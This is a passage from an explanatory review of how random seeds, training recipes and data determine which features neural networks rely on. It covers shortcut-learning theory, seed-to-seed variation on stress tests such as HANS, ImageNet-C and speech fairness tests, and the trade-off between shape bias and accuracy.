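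In another experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks again used the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed that feature from the data, networks of the same kind reached 100%. Relying on the simple feature had therefore lowered accuracy, but an engineer would recognise this only by knowing that 100% was possible. Trying more seeds would probably not have helped, because even ensembles of independently trained networks did not use the complex features in these datasets.

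A network's initial weights may already favour one feature. Hermann and colleagues report that, in a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, networks trained with two equally predictive features usually represented one preferentially, typically the one that a linear probe could read most easily from the untrained network. Some networks relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it. According to Shah and colleagues, the study also found that training can suppress reliance on correlated features, so a feature may lose influence while it is still useful.

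### Why learning one feature slows the others

This suppression follows from how training weights its examples. Suppose that a core feature is always right and that a more available shortcut is right on all but a share λ of the training examples. With the usual logistic loss, the influence of each example on the next update is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^γ)

where γ is the example's margin, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Learning then proceeds as follows:

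1. At the start, all margins are close to 0, so every example has a weight of 0.5 and both features can grow.
2. The shortcut grows faster because it is more available.
3. The margins rise on the examples where the shortcut is right. At a margin of 3, an example's weight has fallen to 0.047.
4. The core feature has to learn from the same examples, so its growth slows too.
5. The examples where the shortcut is wrong now have large weights, about 0.95 at a margin of −3, but there may be too few of them to make up for the loss.

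If the shortcut fails on 10% of examples, the average weight that drives the core feature in step 5 is 0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.14, compared with 0.5 at the start. If the shortcut never fails, the average is 0.047.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this competition can keep a network from learning the core feature. Each example in the paper's model has d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (XOR), so neither input alone predicts it. The third input is the shortcut, and the rest are random.

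The two-layer ReLU network trains in three phases. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially in this phase, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. In the last and longest phase, the large margins slow the growth of the shortcut weights and almost stop the growth of the XOR weights.

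As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with about as much data as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Over random initial weights and training data, the probability of this outcome approaches 1, so changing the random seed would almost never prevent it.

The proof assumes correct labels, fresh examples at every step and specific ranges for the learning rate, batch size, number of hidden units and initial weights. It also requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. When λ is small, the failure barely lowers ordinary accuracy, because a network that always follows the shortcut is still right on a fraction 1 − λ of examples.

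If λ stays fixed, the core feature may eventually catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified version with a single hidden unit. The shortcut stops growing at a margin of γ* = ln[(1 − λ)/λ], where the examples it gets wrong pull as hard as those it gets right. If the core feature's weight is w₀ at that point, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of

τ = ln(√γ* / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ*]

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

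| Examples on which the shortcut fails | γ* | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

The length of training could therefore decide which feature dominates the final network. This part of the theory is preliminary because it covers only one unit and ignores the core feature's effect on the margins while that feature is still small. Simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units agree with the theory's general prediction. When the shortcut failed often enough, some units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut.

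*Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that separate groups of units learned the two features. The units whose shortcut weights had not risen sharply at the start learned the core feature. The seed may therefore influence which units learn which feature, even when it hardly changes the network's overall balance between the features.

Larger image classifiers show a related pattern. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers on images with a shortcut and others on images without it. No single block of layers accounted for the resulting errors. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mainly by losing the core feature.

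### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the order of learning with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel of a very wide network barely changes during training, and it can be split into eigenfunctions, patterns over the inputs that the network learns independently. With squared-error loss, the share of the error that remains in a pattern after time t is

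remaining error = e^(−ηκt)

where η is the learning rate and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, the second still has 63% of its error when the first has only 1% left.

For a linear network, Lim and colleagues showed that large clusters of training examples produce large eigenvalues. In a typical biased dataset, the examples that fit the shortcut form the largest clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps a larger influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the size of the network's weight in the direction of a cluster is

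weight = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m the distance of its centre from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Consider two clusters with m = 1, one with 45% of the examples and the other with 5%. When v = 1, the larger cluster's weight is 6.5 times the smaller one's (0.31 and 0.048). When v = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2. The preference therefore depends on the spread of the examples as well as on their numbers.

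This can be reconciled with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. A linear network can be insensitive to how strongly each feature appears in the input, which Hermann and colleagues varied, and still respond to how many examples fit the shortcut, which Lim and colleagues varied.

Lim and colleagues' theory assumes normally distributed clusters whose centres are about equally far from the origin. They also tested its predictions on pretrained ResNet-18 networks. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the labels in advance.

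### When seeds lead to different strategies

In these theories, the data and the architecture almost completely determine which feature a run relies on, but this is not the case for fine-tuned text classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

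Some copies relied on word overlap. Such a network may accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat", because the two sentences share their main words. Others took more account of sentence structure. To find out whether these were separate kinds of solution, Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two networks in varying proportions:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

They then measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary validation data. If two networks each have a loss of 0.5 and their halfway mixture has a loss of 0.9, a barrier of 0.4 separates them. Barriers were usually low between networks with the same strategy but high between networks with different strategies. So the strategies occupied separate basins, or regions of low loss.

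More training did not always bring the groups together. In a related task, identifying duplicate questions, networks near the boundary between basins sometimes moved to the larger group, but those near the centre of either basin became more settled there. The basin a network occupies early in training may therefore predict its final strategy. Juneja and colleagues did not explain why the seeds led to different basins. Perhaps neither strategy was much easier to learn, so small differences in data order could determine which one a network learned.

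Accuracy on the standard validation set gave some information about which strategy a network used, since the two groups had significantly different accuracy distributions. However, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 study of the same 100 copies, describes their scores as nearly identical. The study also reports that comparing the networks' internal activations on ordinary examples could separate the two strategies.

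An engineer could therefore detect the split without unusual test sentences, by comparing networks in pairs instead of looking at their individual scores. This would not show which group relied on word overlap. A barrier between two networks also does not prove that they rely on different features, because some barriers may disappear when researchers reorder the neurons.

### Seeds that diverge while loss falls

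Language models trained from scratch can also become less alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of Pythia, a family of small language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much two models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

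divergence = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/p′(s)]

Here p(s) and p′(s) are the probabilities that the two models assign to token s, and a divergence of 0 means their predictions are identical. The divergence can grow while both models improve. In an invented example with two models, J and K, the correct next word is "cat".

| Next word | Both models, early | Model J, later | Model K, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
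| dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| bird | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| fish | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word. It falls from 1.39 to 0.69 for both models and is equal throughout, so it does not show the divergence between them, which rises from 0 to 0.73.

The Pythia models went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token.
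- From step 16 to 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token was.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster.

The loss fell throughout training, even while the models were diverging sharply from one another. The smallest models never really converged again and ended training about as different from one another as they had started. Models trained from different seeds agreed most on common tokens and function words such as "the", and least on rare tokens and content words such as nouns. An average over all tokens can therefore hide disagreement about particular kinds of words.

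These measurements compare only predictions, so they cannot show whether two seeds used the context in different ways or used the same cues to different degrees. The timing also may not generalize, because the early phases overlapped with a gradual increase in the learning rate. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar late pattern in BERT models, with a sharp divergence followed by slow reconvergence, but the available checkpoints were too sparse to show the first two phases.

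## Do equally accurate runs behave alike under changed conditions?

Equally accurate runs often behave differently under changed conditions. Networks that differ only in their seeds and score within about a percentage point of each other on ordinary test data can differ by tens of points on a stress test. But a lower score on such a test doesn't by itself show that a network relies on a different feature. A network may do badly on blurred photographs because it prefers texture to shape, or because it is worse at recognising anything blurred. The clearest evidence of different feature use comes from language models, because researchers can write sentences in which two cues point to different answers.

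### A broad test in 2020

D'Amour and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison in 2020, covering photographs, medical images, text, health records and genetics. In each field, they trained models that differed in the seed or another seemingly arbitrary choice, and checked that they scored nearly the same on standard tests. They then stress-tested the models to see how much the results varied, whether the standard scores predicted the stress-test results, and whether the differences were systematic.

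Besides measuring accuracy on subgroups and on shifted data, they used contrastive tests, which change one property of an input and record how the model's output changes. These tests give the most direct evidence of feature bias because the rest of the input stays the same.

A simple epidemic model from the same paper shows how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The standard formula for the share of people infected at the peak is

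peak = 1 − [1 + ln(βD)] / (βD)

which gives 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, its forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

### Corrupted photographs

For the vision experiments, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different seeds. They also ran 30 fine-tunings of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another image collection. The BiT runs differed in more than their seeds, because ten runs used each of three schemes for setting the initial weights.

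The stress tests were ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across runs, with ImageNet-C corruptions at their strongest level.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
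| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 22 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the originals. With 50,000 pictures and independent errors, measurement noise would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000), or 0.18 percentage points, so more than 99% of the variance in the pixelation scores reflects real differences between runs. For altered brightness, the same calculation gives a standard deviation from noise of up to 0.22 points, compared with the observed 0.3, so noise could account for about half the variance.

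Pixelation destroys fine texture, so the networks that did worst on it may have relied more on texture. D'Amour and colleagues did not measure shape bias in these networks, so this explanation remains untested. The networks might also differ in how well they handle the sharp edges that pixelation adds.

Averaging the networks' predictions raised accuracy on ImageNet, but on pixelated pictures even the average of all 50 networks did not beat the best single network. The average includes networks that classify pixelated pictures poorly as well as those that classify them well.

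Differences between seeds were even larger on another robustness score. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a formal proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would not change a network's answer. Across only 10 seeds, this score had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points. Seeds that scored higher on one set of test inputs also tended to score higher on a second set, with a correlation of 0.96 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, so the choice of test inputs does not explain all of the variation. The score measures sensitivity to small changes and does not identify the features a network uses.

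### Separating systematic differences from chance

On ObjectNet, accuracy varied much less than on pixelated pictures, so D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the differences could be chance. The test compares the real results with results in which errors fall on the networks at random:

1. Record which networks misclassify each image.
2. Calculate the variance of the networks' accuracies.
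3. Reassign each image's errors to randomly chosen networks, keeping the number of errors on that image the same, and recalculate the variance.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a variance at least as large as the real one.

The invented recipes P and Q, used earlier to explain measurement noise, also illustrate this test. Each has four runs and two images, and two runs misclassify each image. In recipe Q, the same two runs make both errors. If we hold the errors on one image fixed, there are six equally likely ways to assign the two errors on the other. Only one gives a variance as large as recipe Q's, so p = 1/6, or 0.17. In recipe P, only one run misclassifies both images, and five of the six assignments give a variance at least as large, so p = 5/6, or 0.83. Two images are too few to give a small p-value. If the same two runs misclassified each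 of five images, p would be (1/6)⁴, or 0.0008.

For the real networks, the p-values were:

| Networks | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.203 | 0.002 |
| BiT | 0.474 | below 0.001 |

D'Amour and colleagues treat these values as descriptive, not as formal tests. The variation on ImageNet is about what chance would produce, while on ObjectNet some networks are consistently better than others. This agrees with Jordan's later estimates in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, where true accuracy varied more on shifted test sets than on ImageNet.

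Networks of similar overall quality also disagree on individual images. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. They disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the classes that ObjectNet also contains, so the choice of classes does not explain most of the increase.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict the differences?

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the networks on two tests, to check whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on ObjectNet. The correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71). For the ImageNet-C corruptions, all the intervals included zero.

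An engineer comparing the ResNet-50 networks by ImageNet score would therefore learn little about their performance on ObjectNet. The networks' true accuracies on the two datasets could still be closely related. If the reliability of ImageNet accuracy was about 0.083, as Jordan estimated for ResNet-18, even a perfect relation would give an expected correlation of only √0.083 = 0.29. The observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a strong relation or none.

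The higher correlation for BiT may come partly from the three initialisation schemes. If one scheme produced better networks on both tests, the scores would be correlated across all runs even if they were uncorrelated among runs that used the same scheme.

### Small medical tests

The results from medical images are less certain because the test groups were small. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 10 networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

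The test set from the new camera had 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. The researchers compared the two standard deviations and reported a one-sided p-value of 0.007. But if images were equally noisy in both sets, noise alone would make the standard deviation about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as large on the smaller set. A difference between the standard deviations is therefore weak evidence that the new camera exposed real differences between the networks.

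Comparing the networks' predicted probabilities with how often the disease was present gives better evidence. Two networks had similar results for the four familiar cameras but clearly different results for the new one. They seem to process the new camera's images differently, although the comparison does not show which features they use.

Another 10 networks classified skin conditions, and the researchers compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lighter to darker skin. They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much accuracy would vary between networks on random groups of images of the same size.

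| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV showed more variation than a random group of its size usually would. If all the variation were noise and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11%. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results concern differences in accuracy between groups of patients, and a network could be less accurate for one group without relying on different features.

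### Direct changes to medical and genetic features

The experiments with health records come closer to measuring feature bias. The models predicted whether a hospital patient would develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests, and the timing of those tests also carries information. Hospitals do many of them routinely in the morning, so a test at another time may mean a doctor is already worried about the patient.

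D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded time of day in the test data, and in a second version also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The table shows results for five LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, that differed only in their seeds. The scores are for predictions between midnight and 6 a.m., and higher scores mean a model is better at picking out the patients who develop the condition.

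| Test data | Range over five seeds | Seed 1 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 35.42–35.63 | 35.43 | 35.51 |
| Time of day changed | 34.82–35.16 | 35.03 | 34.85 |
| Time changed and other tests removed | 33.72–34.25 | 34.25 | 33.72 |

Seed 5 scored slightly higher than seed 1 on the original records but lost more when the times changed (0.66 points against 0.40). It also lost more when the blood tests were removed as well (1.79 against 1.18). The first comparison is easier to interpret because the blood tests contain medical information as well as signs of how the hospital works. Seed 5's individual risk estimates also changed far more than seed 1's.

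In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day performed as well as the others on ordinary data. In the two-cue model's terms, time of day was an optional shortcut.

In the genetics experiment, the researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants carry nearly the same information, so each model used a different selection of representatives from groups of similar variants. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, with an interval of 0.070 to 0.20. The choice of features clearly caused the differences in behaviour here, although the researchers varied the features deliberately rather than by changing the training seed.

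### Gender cues in language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT-large from scratch with five pretraining seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models with 20 seeds per task. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences were. To test for a gender cue, the researchers compared a sentence about a profession with the same sentence about a woman and about a man:

gender gap = similarity to the woman sentence − similarity to the man sentence

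If a model gives a sentence about a doctor a similarity of 0.6 to the woman sentence and 0.7 to the man sentence, the gap is −0.1. The researchers correlated these gaps with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A high correlation means the model's gaps follow employment statistics, even if the gaps are small. They used a similar measure for pronoun resolution, the task of deciding which person a word such as "she" refers to.

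| Task | Ordinary test score | Correlation of gender gap with employment | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87–0.90 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.40) |
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0–96.5% | 0.26–0.51 | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.28) |

Models with similar ordinary test scores followed gender stereotypes to quite different degrees. Because the test sentences change only the gender or the profession, this is direct evidence that the models use features differently. It also supports the researchers' conclusion that a model can be accurate without relying heavily on gender.

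The relation between accuracy and the gender cue is less certain than the intervals suggest. The 100 models for each task came from only five pretrained models, and those with the same pretraining seed tended to be alike. We can estimate the share of variance that comes from the pretraining seed from the paper's F statistics, which compare the variation between and within the five groups:

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

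For sentence similarity, F was 9.66 for the gender cue and 5.66 for accuracy, which gives shares of 30% and 19%. For pronoun resolution, the shares are 26% and 71%. The 100 models then carry roughly as much information about the correlation as

100 / (1 + 19 × share for the cue × share for accuracy)

independent models, or about 48 for sentence similarity and 22 for pronoun resolution. The approximate intervals widen to −0.08 to 0.47 and −0.35 to 0.49. The data rule out a very strong relation between the measured scores but not a moderate one.

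### A hundred models and a word-overlap shortcut

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the 100 copies of BERT-base in which Juneja and colleagues later found separate basins.

The 100 models learned from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. They also all labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

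McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that detects simple shortcuts. One shortcut, relying on word overlap, works for many MNLI pairs but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS also includes pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer. All 100 models scored between 93% and 98% on those pairs, so they were not rejecting every pair with overlapping words.

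On pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The range was even wider for some kinds of sentence:

| What the second sentence gets wrong | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Misreads a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
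| Misreads a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Misreads a pair joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Misreads a passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Measurement noise is far too small to explain the first four rows. Even in a test with only 100 independent sentence pairs, noise would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

HANS gives more direct evidence of feature use than accuracy on blurred pictures. In the two-cue model, the pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer have q = 1 and p = 0, so accuracy on them equals 1 − b. By this estimate, reliance on word overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 across the 100 models. The estimate treats every wrong answer as a use of the shortcut, although a model might sometimes give that answer for another reason. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes the worst models' strategy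 as close to ignoring word order.

The seed affected some errors more than others. Almost every model failed on passive sentences, so repeating the training would not have fixed that problem. On sentences with subject and object swapped, a model could fail every time or be right on most pairs, depending on the seed.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with their five BERT-large models, each fine-tuned on MNLI from 20 seeds. Scores on the main MNLI test ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and their rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27). The narrow range of MNLI scores may again have made a relation hard to detect. Juneja and colleagues did find that MNLI accuracy was distributed differently in their two groups of BERT-base models.

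Ordinary accuracy better predicted results on some other stress tests. Its correlation with accuracy on sentences with added spelling mistakes was 0.40 or 0.43, depending on the kind of text. Spelling mistakes make the original task harder without deliberately making two cues conflict, so a model with better general skill may do better both with and without them. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that did well on one did not necessarily do well on another.

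### Are differences in social bias real?

Studies of newer language models disagree about how much the seed affects social bias, partly because the tests differ in quality. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 pretraining seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes that Fehlauer and colleagues studied. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally stable across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked.

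Even so, the models often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as when two models choose evenly and independently among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions. Their disagreements do not show that they use different features, because models can also disagree through independent errors.

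Scores on gender-bias tests varied considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this variation comes from unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, rather than from real differences in bias, but they did not separate the two explanations. Jordan's estimator could separate them if researchers had each model's answer to every item.

In an older study by D'Amour and colleagues, five pretrained BERT models differed by up to 3.35 points on StereoSet, whose score combines sensible word choice with avoidance of stereotypes. That difference was larger than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard. Here too, it could reflect noise in the test as well as differences between the seeds.

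In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Each test compares a model's responses to a question with and without the biasing cue, so it directly measures reliance on that cue. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each.

Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison is rough because bias scores run from −1 to 1 and MMLU accuracy from 0 to 1. Bias patterns averaged over seeds correlated moderately with those of the originally released fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers used a fine-tuning method that needed less compute than the original developers' method, which may account for some of the difference.

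Itzhak and colleagues next fine-tuned each model on the data originally used for the other. Models that shared pretraining had more similar bias patterns than models that shared fine-tuning data, and the same was true of fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. This suggests that fine-tuning seeds mostly change the strength of biases established in pretraining. However, each comparison involved only two pretrained models, which differed in architecture as well as training data.

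Whether runs seem to behave alike can depend on what researchers measure. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a model to answer in a particular style, using three seeds. Stereotyped answers rose in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, but only the largest increase had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

By contrast, *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias in a Llama model's internal activations and found that the measure varied little across three fine-tuning seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The model's answers could still vary between seeds, since a model can represent information without using it.

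### Larger differences in speech recognition

Some of the strongest recent evidence that seeds matter comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobooks. On new audiobook recordings, the six word error rates (transcription mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken) were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points.

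The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. With six seeds, this would happen by chance one time in six if the two scores were unrelated, so it is not evidence of a trade-off. The variation between seeds is better established. When the researchers enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation across seeds of the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

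Error rates for groups of speakers also varied with the seed. Black speakers had the highest error rate in a test that compared ethnic groups, and their rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide because it accounts for the choice of recordings but not the seed. Differences in overall accuracy explained little of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, measured relative to the overall error rate, but almost all of the variation in the accent ratio, which had a correlation of 0.94 with overall error.

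These are differences in accuracy, and Ginjala and colleagues did not identify the sound features that caused them. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap to 78% of its original value. All runs started from the same weights, so the order of the training data is a likely cause of the remaining variation, although small differences in how the hardware did the calculations could also have contributed.

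Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's effect. In 23 of 30 comparisons of group differences, changing the seed caused more variation than changing how much the model compressed the audio when training used 460 hours. With 960 hours, it did so in only 6. The researchers could not tell whether the amount or the variety of the data mattered more, but going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had increased the variation between seeds.

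## Do accuracy and feature bias move together across training methods and architectures?

Accuracy and feature bias often move together, but the direction depends on what researchers vary. More accurate networks tend to have a higher shape bias across architectures trained in the same way, but a lower shape bias across ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. These results come from the cue-conflict test, which uses images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, and recent studies question whether that test measures shape bias properly.

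### Opposite trends in the same study

In their 2020 conference paper on texture bias, Hermann and colleagues trained 16 high-performing architectures on ImageNet with the same hyperparameters. Shape bias rose with accuracy, and so did shape match, the share of images on which a network's prediction matches the shape. Texture match had no significant relation to accuracy. The more accurate architectures therefore seem to be better at predicting shape without predicting texture less often.

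The researchers then kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed its training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
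| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + augmenting 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Most of the 5.5-point loss in accuracy comes late. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raise shape bias by 16.6 points and cost only 0.7 points of accuracy. The other three changes raise it by another 26.1 points and cost 4.8. Accuracy on sketches follows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 7.4 points from colour distortion, blur and noise and only 0.7 from the rest. (The paper gives the same three cue-conflict figures for the blur row and for a network trained with noise alone, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

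Colour distortion on its own raised both shape bias and accuracy, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. That is about twice the typical difference between two runs of the same recipe, if accuracy varied between seeds as much as it did in D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks. When Hermann and colleagues trained on the centre of each picture instead of random crops, colour distortion raised shape bias from 25.2% to 33.3%, and accuracy hardly changed (69.7% to 69.9%). Shape bias can therefore rise without lowering accuracy.

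SimCLR trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a higher shape bias than an ordinary supervised network (37.0% compared with 21.9%) but a lower accuracy (69.2% compared with 75.8%). A supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentation had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, both higher than the ordinary network's, so a higher shape bias did not always come with lower accuracy. The networks came from different code, so augmentation may not be the only difference between them.

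### Random crops and learning rates

Standard ImageNet training uses a random crop of each picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape less reliable, because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves its texture visible. They compared random crops with centre crops in four architectures.

| Architecture | Shape bias: random crops | Shape bias: centre crops | Accuracy: random crops | Accuracy: centre crops |
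|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

In every architecture, random crops raised accuracy and lowered shape bias. The lower shape bias may not have caused the higher accuracy, because random crops also give a network more varied training images, which could raise its accuracy whichever cue it relies on.

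Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on 16 broad classes with a range of learning rates and weight decays, averaging three runs for each setting. Higher learning rates and higher weight decays were both associated with a higher shape bias. Shape match was highest at the highest learning rate that still trained the network reliably. They suggest that a high learning rate makes training noisier, which may have an effect similar to adding noise to the pictures.

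The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim than its main text, which describes this as another trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. Accuracy depended much more on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay than on the learning rate itself. Two networks with the same product but different learning rates could therefore have similar accuracy and different shape biases.

### How pooling changes a correlation

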